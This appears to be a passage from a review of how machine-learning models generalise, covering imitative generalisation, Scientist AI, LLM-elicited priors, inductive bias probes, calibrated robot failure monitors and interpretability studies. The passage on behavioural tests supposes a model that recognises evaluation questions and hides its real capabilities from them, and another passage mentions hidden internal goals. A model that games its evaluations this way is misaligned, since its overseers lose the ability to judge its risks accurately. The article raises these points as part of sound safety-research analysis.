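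| Text z | Plausibility according to people | log prior | Probability of correct label | Sum over 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If the lower half is mostly white, it is a husky" | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 0.99 | −1.0 | −12.5 |
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | 1 in 10 | −2.3 | 0.95 | −5.1 | −7.4 |

An algorithm that used only the fit would choose the rule about snow. When people's judgments also count, the description of the dog leads by 5.1 in natural log probability, which makes it about 160 times as probable as the snow rule. People who have read the description can then recognise a husky on grass.

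More photographs of the same kind would reverse this result. Each one adds about 0.04 to the relative score of the snow rule, which moves ahead after about 220 photographs. As with the simple machine, extra data from familiar conditions strengthen the wrong conclusion.

A better text would be "A husky looks like a wolf, and whoever took these pictures found huskies only on snow." Suppose people judge this to have a 1 in 50 probability and it fits as well as the snow rule. Its total is then −4.9, and neither rival overtakes it however many photographs there are. The text also states the assumption a user would want to know about before labelling dogs on grass. But the search has to find this text first, and the formula doesn't ensure that it will.

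Barnes chose dogs because they are familiar, but the labellers could use an existing guide to dog breeds or make notes from the labelled photographs. The method is meant for tasks where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to work out from examples.

Richard Ngo, another AI-safety researcher, asked whether it would be enough to train a network to explain each prediction and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that such explanations may not match the network's actual reasoning. Kulveit makes a similar point about the reasons people give. In imitative generalisation, a text gets credit only for the predictions people make using it.

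### Whether people can judge the text

A text containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long. Barnes compares the problem to that of a blind person labeling photographs from written instructions, who would have to calculate the position of every edge from the pixels. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with written annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears." The person could then use the ear detector without knowing how it works.

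However, annotations can be false. If someone labelled the network's snow detector "husky", the annotated network would fit the training photographs just as well. To catch this, a judge would have to notice that the detector responds to snow and not to a dog's ears, tail or coat. Barnes thinks it is unclear what kind of annotations would let people understand a network well enough to use all its knowledge or judge its plausibility.

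Christiano originally hoped that nobody would need to read all of z, because amplification or debate could bring up the passages that matter for a particular question. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gets help with those from AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Lukas Finnveden asked why assisted people could not consult the past data directly. Barnes answered that they might have to go through the entire data set for a single question, whereas the search for z does that work once.

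*Notes on Learning the Prior* accepts that this could work for predictions, since a person labelling one photograph needs only the passages about similar dogs. But the prior is a judgement about the whole text. Suppose z contains 1,000 statements, and people are 99% sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is 1 in 23,000 if the statements are independent, but 99% if they are either all true or all false. People therefore need to know how the statements depend on one another, but they can keep only a few in mind at a time.

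Geoffrey Irving, also an AI-safety researcher, considered whether the plausibility of a whole text could be computed from judgements about small groups of statements. This fails even for a roll of a four-sided die. The statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are each true half the time. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the third statement is "it is 2 or 3" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. A judge who saw only two statements at a time could not tell the two sets apart, so a dishonest debater could defend an impossible text by citing the plausibility of each pair.

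People also can't simply divide z into independent chapters and judge each one separately. Irving points out that a language model may be able to move from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" through a long series of slightly different sentences. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so the series has no natural place to divide it. Bowman and colleagues had produced such sequences with a real model, although theirs were less tidy and sometimes jumped from a claim to its opposite.

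*Notes on Learning the Prior* identifies a clear research question, which is what patterns of dependence make judgements about small groups misleading, but leaves open whether it is worth pursuing. By about a year after his original post, Christiano had become less optimistic, writing that z would need to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. Judging z would then require much the same understanding of a network's internals as judging the network itself.

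### Mistaken and deceived judges

Ngo also objected that people are very bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are, which he thought was the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly adds data. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists still favour the simple and elegant ones. She added that nobody has a better prior than the best judgement of a person with AI assistance. If such people thought the network's prior was better, they could adopt it.

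This reply assumes people know when to defer to the network. They can reject the snow rule because they know a lot about dogs and photographs. Barnes admits it is much less clear how to help people understand instructions about protein folding, and people would presumably find it just as hard to judge which of those instructions are plausible.

The text may also contain claims that no person can check, such as "Skin lesions with this texture are usually cancerous." The second term of the score uses the past cases to test this claim at the clinics that supplied them. Those cases contain no evidence about whether it holds at a new clinic, so only the prior bears on that question. The judges therefore have the most influence over claims about new conditions, which are often the hardest for them to check.

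The assumptions can at least be stated with uncertainty. Christiano wants z to include ranges, such as the claim that one infected person infects between 2 and 3 others on average at the start of an epidemic. In the epidemic model described earlier, that range would put the peak share of infected people between 15% and 30%. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds, however, that in all the concrete descriptions of the method, it seems to select only the text with the highest score, so other texts that score nearly as well have no effect on the predictions.

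Selecting the highest score also favours texts that people have overrated. If the search compares 1,000 equally good texts, and the judges' errors in log prior are random with a standard deviation of 2, the winner's score will be about 6.5 too high on average. That is more than the 5.1 that separated the two husky rules. Asking more judges would reduce random errors, but not errors caused by a phrase that misleads most judges. Collecting fresh judgements during the search corrects the network that imitates the judges, but not the judges' own mistakes.

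An intensive search might even produce text with information hidden in patterns that mean nothing to people. Christiano answers that such patterns wouldn't help, because text scores higher only if it helps a person predict. That holds as long as the networks imitate people accurately on unusual texts. He also expects the final network, if it is an image classifier, to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a network rewarded for imitating people could still have other goals internally, so the method may not remove the second danger that motivated it.

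Christiano also recognised from the start that developers would need a practical reason to use the method, so the search has to be nearly as easy as ordinary training and the predictions on familiar cases about as accurate. But gradient descent can't improve a text the way it adjusts weights. Christiano and Barnes suggest that people could propose texts or changes to them, and that a network could learn to make similar proposals.

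### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also represents assumptions as statements but does not ask people to rate them. Its world model generates theories about the causes of the data, and its inference machine uses these theories to give the probability of an answer to any question. Each additional bit needed to write down a theory halves its prior probability, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely.

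People still influence the prior when they choose the language the system uses to measure length. In a language whose basic terms describe pixel brightness, "mostly white in the lower half" is short and "looks like a wolf" is extremely long. In a language with words for animals, the difference would be far smaller and might be reversed. The choice of language is an important open question in the proposal.

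Scientist AI also differs in averaging over all plausible theories. Suppose that the two husky theories have equal weight after fitting. For a wolf-like dog on grass, the snow theory gives a 1% probability of a husky and the other gives 95%. The average is 48%, so the user can see that the data do not settle the matter, whereas a system that had picked the snow theory would confidently answer 1%. Bengio's group wants to use this averaging approach in a guardrail that would block an action if some sufficiently plausible theory, or some plausible reading of the safety rules, implied that it was harmful.

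There are too many theories to average over one by one, so a neural network has to approximate the average. The world model can generate artificial training cases for the network, including cases that are rare in real data. Under the proposal, the approximation should improve with more computing power, but when computing power is limited, the network's inductive bias can still affect the answers. Researchers have tried the underlying methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up.

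*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team Bengio led at the nonprofit LawZero, describes a newer design. A component called the Explainer suggests relevant statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average over the Explainer's statements. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper argues mathematically that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system if stated conditions hold. LawZero also says the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without accepting everything in it.

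The Predictor's two ways of answering should agree. In the husky example, a direct answer should also be 48%, since 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.48. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models already have this consistency without special training. If they lack it, their answers depend on how someone breaks up the question. Scientist AI is still in development. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

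### Experiments with priors from language models

Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of imitative generalisation. Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" in 2021 and later said in an interview that no version anyone had in mind seemed likely to work. Researchers have tested the much simpler idea that a language model can supply a useful prior for a small statistical model. In these experiments, nobody has to judge a long text, and the test cases mostly resemble the data used to fit the model.

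*LLM-Prior* (2025) asked a language model to turn verbal descriptions into priors for a proportion, such as how often a coin lands heads. When the description contained no information, the model correctly made every proportion equally likely. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that models could suggest whether one quantity rises or falls with another, but the moderately strong priors they suggested were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

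Zou and Liu (2026) ran a more demanding test in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave each model the names of a data set's variables and asked it to estimate each variable's weight, with a standard deviation. They then fitted linear models to as few as 20 cases, starting from either these estimates or standard priors centred on zero. The table shows the average error on held-out cases after fitting to 20 cases. One of the two California data sets has real housing variables but artificial outcomes.

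| Data | Best of three priors centred on zero | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|
| New York housing, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| California housing, artificial outcomes | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| California housing, real outcomes | 1.726 | 2.162 |

The New York records date from after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them. When Zou and Liu replaced the variable names with "feature 1", "feature 2" and so on, Claude returned the same uninformative prior every time, so the benefit came from what the names mean.

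The bad result on the real California data came from a few houses very unlike the 20 used for fitting. Without those houses, the language model's prior had an error of 0.686, compared with 0.722 for the standard prior that had performed best overall. Predicting the unusual houses is the part of the experiment closest to extrapolation, and the language model's prior did worse there. But a combined prior from both language models, which was much more confident, had an error of only 1.093 on all the houses, so the extreme cases are not evidence against language models in general.

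The errors in the guesses were also correlated, at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, reworded requests and the two models. Averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using one. Much of the error arose because the models described each variable's effect on its own, whereas a weight should describe the effect with the other variables held fixed. With the two identical rain gauges, the same mistake would give each gauge a weight of 1, because the river rises 1 centimetre for every millimetre that either gauge records. The predicted rise would then be twice the actual rise.

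Zou and Liu's analysis also shows when a wrong guess does harm. For n cases with independent, standardised variables, a guess for one weight improves the estimate, compared with having no prior, as long as

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

where δ is the error of the guess, τ is its stated standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, a guess that is off by 0.5 and has a stated standard deviation of 0.3 helps for up to 14 cases and does harm beyond that. If the stated standard deviation is 0.4, the same guess helps however many cases there are. Overconfidence can therefore make a tolerable guess harmful, and language models state their confidence badly. Zou and Liu cite a study by Hobor and colleagues in which the 95% intervals of eleven models contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

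In a wider test on 18 problems, the language model's guesses clearly helped on six and hurt on four. Zou and Liu then used the data to decide how far to trust the guesses. A rule that had to either accept or reject each guess accepted a harmful one. Mixing the language model's prior with a standard one, and weighting each by how well it explained the data, was safer. This works only when some data bear on the guess, and before a model is used in new conditions, no data bear on the assumptions that matter only there.

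## Finding a trained model's assumptions by testing its behaviour

Imitative generalisation and Scientist AI would change how an algorithm arrives at its assumptions. A tester can instead try to infer an already trained network's assumptions from its behaviour. Extrapolations are more informative for this than ordinary scores. With the two identical rain gauges, for example, the forecast for a storm over one gauge shows how the training procedure divided the weights. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general test based on this idea, called an inductive bias probe.

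### How the probe works

A foundation model is a network that developers train on one broad task, usually predicting the next item in a sequence, and then adapt to other tasks. The tester starts with a hypothesis, called a world model, about what the network has learned. This world model consists of a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to a state.

The simplest case that Vafa and colleagues studied is a walker on a line with up to five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each input is a list of moves: left (L), right (R) or stay. The lists "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2, and "RR" ends at position 3. The network has learned to predict the next move in such lists, and the hypothesis is that it keeps track of the position. The probe has five steps:

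1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 lists of moves and give each one the label of its final position.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's answers for other lists.
5. Repeat this 100 times with new labels, and compare the answers to pairs of lists across all the copies.

The probe compares a network's answers with each other instead of marking them right or wrong, because the hypothesis may allow several ways of extending 100 examples. If the network relies on position, every copy should give "R" and "RRL" the same answer, and the "respecting state" score measures how far this holds. The copies should also give "R" and "RR" different answers about half the time, since the labels of positions 2 and 3 are independent. The "distinguishing state" score measures this. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A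 network that always gave the label 1 would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states.

When the answers are numbers, such as forces, the probe compares the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and adapts to the same kind of examples. If the oracle's answers for two inputs are close, the network's should be too.

### Planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other things. Under this law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

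Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that can predict orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. On held-out systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

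The probe gave a very different result. The labels in the small data sets were linear functions of the planet's state (the masses, relative position and relative velocity). After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

To see what the network used in place of Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force. They then ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five random samples of solar systems.

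| Source | Formula for the force (up to a constant) | Missing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² | none |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) | m₂, r |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂, r |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | m₁, r |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance divides the force by four, but three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses. With an oracle's predictions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information and symbolic regression could find the law. Training on simpler systems of two bodies with comparable masses did not help. The resulting formula was m₁/exp(r).

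Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the network doesn't follow Newton's law. They applied one fine-tuned network to all five samples, and symbolic regression can return different formulas for similar data when it is repeated, as it did for the collisions of atomic nuclei.

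They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times. It had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

### The walker and the game of Othello

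In the walker test, scores were high with two positions and fell with more. With five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it, and a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Both models had always predicted legal moves.

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A transformer trained on 20 million games predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time, but after fine-tuning on small data sets it scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer fine-tuned on the same data sets from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore made the network less likely to distinguish boards.

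Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network groups boards by their legal moves, since predicting a legal move requires nothing more. They recalculated the distinguishing score and got 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Four other architectures showed the same pattern. The assumption that boards with the same legal moves are equivalent does no harm when predicting moves, but it is wrong for deciding which player has more discs.

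Across five architectures, a small sample, networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on three new tasks about the board. But after training on games, the transformer could learn to identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, against 75% for the untrained version, although its probe scores were no better. So training on games can help a network learn a new task even when its probe score is low.

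### Disputes about the orbital experiment

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, uses the orbital experiment to illustrate the common mistake of treating success at one stage of learning as evidence of success at another. Two other 2026 papers question what caused the failure.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with its own random numbers, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned the bins' layout only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate 1/r² accurately.

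They then trained transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each one received. When they read quantities out of the networks' internals, a transformer with 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was 0.999. Two positions are enough for a short time step Δt, because

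next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on the current position if the star's mass is known. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the original experiment the masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times that of the sun, and two positions don't reveal the mass, so a network restricted to two would have predicted badly.

The transformers given more past positions also predicted orbits better, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick one that fits ellipses. An ellipse describes a planet's orbit only if nothing disturbs the planet, whereas a force law can be extended to include a passing third body. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn the force will do better in unfamiliar conditions.

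This result also makes low probe scores harder to interpret. If the star's mass is known, an ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. But a linear function of position and velocity is generally not linear in the dimensions of the ellipse. A network that represents orbits as ellipses could therefore extrapolate badly in the probe even if it has lost no information about position and velocity.

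Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. When they repeated the orbital experiment, a simple linear readout recovered Newton's inverse-square relation from the original network with a correlation above 0.90, but the correlation fell to about 0.05 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had discarded speed and distance and relied on quantities that stay constant during an orbit, such as mass. This is consistent with the three formulas in the table that contain a mass but no distance.

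A successful readout shows that the network contains the information but not that the network uses it, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour. Fine-tuning can also make the original network seem to have learned more than it did. In a simulation of supernova explosions, Internò and colleagues found that a fine-tuned network estimated energy well although the original had failed to learn the dynamics.

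The probe therefore measures a network together with a fine-tuning procedure. This suits someone who plans to fine-tune the network on a few examples, but it is weaker evidence about the assumptions behind the original network's orbit predictions.

### A guarantee with a stated assumption

The assumption behind a statistical guarantee is written down, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from robotics. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In the paper, a small monitor reads the network's internal signals, calculates a failure score at each step, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

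The user sets a maximum share α of successful episodes with a false alarm and a minimum share β of failures that the monitor must detect before or as they happen. An algorithm looks for a threshold that meets both targets, using calibration episodes, whose outcomes are known. Suppose α is 20% and 80 of these episodes were successful. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate were 20%, the expected number of false alarms would be 16, and the chance of six or fewer would be 0.18%. The algorithm requires this chance to be at most 0.25%, so it would accept six false alarms but not seven. The requirement is strict because the algorithm tries many thresholds. It applies the same test to missed failures and returns no threshold if none passes both tests.

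The probability that every accepted threshold meets both targets is at least 90% if new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Exchangeable means that shuffling the new and old episodes together would not change their statistics.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the guarantee in 14 runs on simulated tasks. They held out some tasks in each run, and in eight runs they held out a whole skill, such as pushing buttons. On new episodes of familiar tasks, both targets were met in every run where the algorithm found a threshold. Results were mixed on unseen tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

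| Maximum false alarms (α) | Minimum early detections (β) | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm target held on unseen tasks | Detection target held on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
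| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Podolinsky and colleagues treat these figures as trends because there were few runs and some shared the same unseen tasks. They also tested max-conformal calibration, a common alternative that controls only false alarms. It returned a threshold in every run. At the same values of α, it met the false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and 0% to 21% on unseen ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method is guaranteed to meet the target only on average over many calibration sets.

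The stricter method probably did better on unseen tasks because it left a margin. With α at 20%, its false-alarm rate averaged 10% on familiar tasks, so the average could rise to 16% on unseen tasks and still be below the target.

Because the assumption is explicit, an operator who gives the robot a new kind of task knows beforehand that the guarantee no longer applies, and can supervise the robot or collect new calibration episodes. The version of FourCastNet that underestimated Hurricane Lee came with no such warning.

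But exchangeability is a very broad assumption. Any systematic change breaks it, even a new lamp or a worn gripper, though many such changes may be harmless. A user can easily see that a new task breaks the assumption but can rarely confirm that it holds. A user who knows that the guarantee no longer holds still doesn't know how much worse the monitor will be.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate a minimum probability that an alarm signals a real failure:

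πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of episodes that fail. It was about 58% in the calibration episodes, so with α at 20% and β at 35%, at least 71% of alarms should be real. For a robot that fails in only 10% of episodes, the same targets guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are real. This assumption is narrower and easier to check, since an operator can estimate the failure rate from the robot's records.

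### The limits of behavioural tests

A behavioural test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Hydrologists use the differential split-sample test for a drier climate because they expect one. The inductive bias probe similarly needs a hypothesis about the state, and a low score doesn't show which other hypothesis is right. Vafa and colleagues were able to test a second hypothesis for Othello, legal moves, but tested only Newton's state for the orbits. They acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that would construct the hypothesis automatically.

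Testers also need a theory of the system to interpret the results. Suppose a developer asks a model 500 questions to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. If the model were only a table of dangerous answers to those questions, the developer would judge it dangerous, although it couldn't answer any others. The developer would also judge a model safe if it detected the test questions and passed them to a harmless component, even if it answered everything else with its full knowledge.

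Few people would worry that a current language model is such a table, but the 500 answers would be the same either way, so their confidence depends on what they believe about how networks learn. The developer can rule out the table by testing the model on new questions written after training. The model that recognises tests is harder to rule out, because it may recognise the new questions as a test too.

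A developer who concludes from a test that a model is safe assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that the test questions represent the requests people will make. Adding more kinds of questions doesn't remove the second assumption, because scores on one unfamiliar data set can be a poor guide to scores on another, as Boglioni and colleagues found. If developers don't state these assumptions, two experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same test without noticing that they disagree about the assumptions rather than the results.

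## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a network's internals

If researchers could work out a network's rule from its internal signals on familiar inputs, they could predict its answers to unfamiliar inputs without running it on them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on small networks, using a task that two different rules solve equally well.

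### Counting and nesting

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to pair with an earlier opening one. A running count of opening minus closing parentheses is enough to check both rules. Both require the count to end at zero, and the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below zero. The table includes a third rule that some networks turned out to use, which labels a string true if it starts with an opening parenthesis.

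| String | Running count | Counting | Nesting | First symbol | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | True | True | True | Training |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | True | Training |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True | Final test only |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | False | Final test only |

Counting and nesting agree on every training string, so the task is underspecified by design. The training set had 200,000 different strings, each repeated five times, and the final test had 1,000 strings on which the two rules disagree. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the random seeds and the weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero).

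Every network labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the final test, where the counting rule makes every string true and the nesting rule makes every string false, 66 networks labelled every string true. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings false, but only three labelled all of them false. Many networks fell in between. Changing only a random seed could change the share labelled false by more than 90 percentage points.

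### A leftover rule

Eighteen networks applied the first-symbol rule to the test strings. They can't have relied on it for strings like those in training, because it mislabels about half of the false ones, such as "()))". All 18 were single-layer networks trained without weight decay, and they made up 60% of that group.

Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to override it on familiar strings, but kept the connections that carried it out, and that the override fails on unfamiliar strings. Two observations support this. Many single-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase. And all the single-layer networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused connections, ended up counting. But the evidence is indirect, because they could check individual answers at only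 five saved stages of training.

If they are right, a network can contain a rule that has no detectable effect on its answers to familiar inputs but determines its answers to unfamiliar ones.

### What the attention patterns predicted

A transformer uses attention heads to move information between positions in a sequence. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and each earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its label.

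In "()))", the running count is below zero at the third and fourth positions, which violates the nesting rule. A head that gave those positions weights of 0.4 each and the first two 0.05 each would separate the violations from the other positions. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights separated the two kinds of position, in either direction, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. A network that only counts doesn't need to track where the violations are, so a hierarchical head suggests that the network has learned nesting.

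This guess was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the test strings false. Not having such a head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that labelled most test strings false had none. No single-layer network had a hierarchical head. This correctly suggests that none of them learned nesting, but it doesn't show whether they learned counting or the first-symbol rule.

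Li and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting which networks would follow the nesting rule. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random network that follows the rule above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | New networks with familiar training settings | New networks with an unfamiliar training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
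| Five other statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already tested many networks with the same depth and weight decay doesn't need to look inside a new one, because those settings predict its rule better than its internal patterns do. The internal patterns become useful when the combination of depth and weight decay is new, because the settings are then almost uninformative. A score of 0.73 is well above chance, but it would leave many networks misclassified.

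### What happened when the patterns were removed

A pattern can accompany a rule without helping to carry it out. Researchers usually check this by ablation, disabling part of a network and seeing what changes. Li and colleagues removed any pattern by making every head spread its attention equally over all available positions, then tested the networks again.

The effect of removing a network's attention patterns depended on its type of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the positions where the running count is below zero. A sign-matching head does so only if the count is also below zero at the end of the string, and otherwise favours the remaining positions. Removing the patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less often, as one would expect, but made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more often. Sign-matching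 heads therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though their presence was associated with following it.

Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A malfunction is plausible because every test string has a count that ends at zero and contains at least one violation, a combination that never occurs in the training data. On "())(", a sign-matching head gives little weight to the third position, the only one where the count shows the error, and training never penalised this.

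The result holds when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings, but not when they classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions. In that case, ablating either type of head tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less often. About a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings. Someone who had seen only familiar strings could therefore have predicted nesting from a sign-matching head, but could not have known that the head would interfere with nesting.

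Ablation on familiar strings would not have helped much either. It lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, while its effects on the test strings were often large. The correlation between the two effects across networks was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a part that seems unnecessary in an ordinary ablation test could still be essential under new conditions.

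### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers (about 19 million parameters each) that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

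The pattern used for prediction here was a head that gave the main auxiliary a weight above 0.2 on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly chose the main auxiliary in the new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks did so, and about 40% of the 20 without one. Finding the head therefore improves predictions only moderately.

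The pattern is also harder to interpret than the one for parentheses. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that finds the main one looks exactly like a head that finds the first. Ablating these heads changed the networks' choices on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads seem neither to help nor to interfere.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

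Li and colleagues predicted the general rule that each of many networks would follow. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which individual answers a single language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would get wrong.

One of their tasks gives the model a sentence such as "Tom and Ann were working at the office. Ann decided to give a book to", and the model has to name the person who appears only once. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

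1. Researchers describe how the model solves the task as a few causal steps. Here, the model works out whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second, then outputs the name in that place. "First or second" is the causal variable.
2. Using sentences that the model answers correctly, an algorithm finds the part of the internal signals that carries this variable. When the algorithm copies this part from one sentence into another, the answer should change as the causal steps predict.
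3. The researchers run the model on a new sentence and record the same part of its signals.
4. They copy this part into a number of sentences that the model is known to answer correctly, and leave the other signals as they were.
5. They measure how reliably the answers change as predicted. If they often don't, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new sentence is wrong.

Suppose the new sentence is "Du Fu and Wang Wei were working at the office. Du Fu decided to give a book to". The right answer is the second name, Wang Wei, whereas in the sentence about Tom and Ann it is the first name, Tom. Copying the signal from the new sentence into the one about Tom and Ann should therefore change the answer from Tom to Ann. If the model still answers Tom, it probably did not represent "second" properly in the new sentence.

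Huang and colleagues used four other tasks: deciding whether a price lies within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books. For each of the five tasks, they made two changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifted settings.

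The table compares it with the best of four versions of a confidence score, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. As before, the figures measure how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that appears once | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
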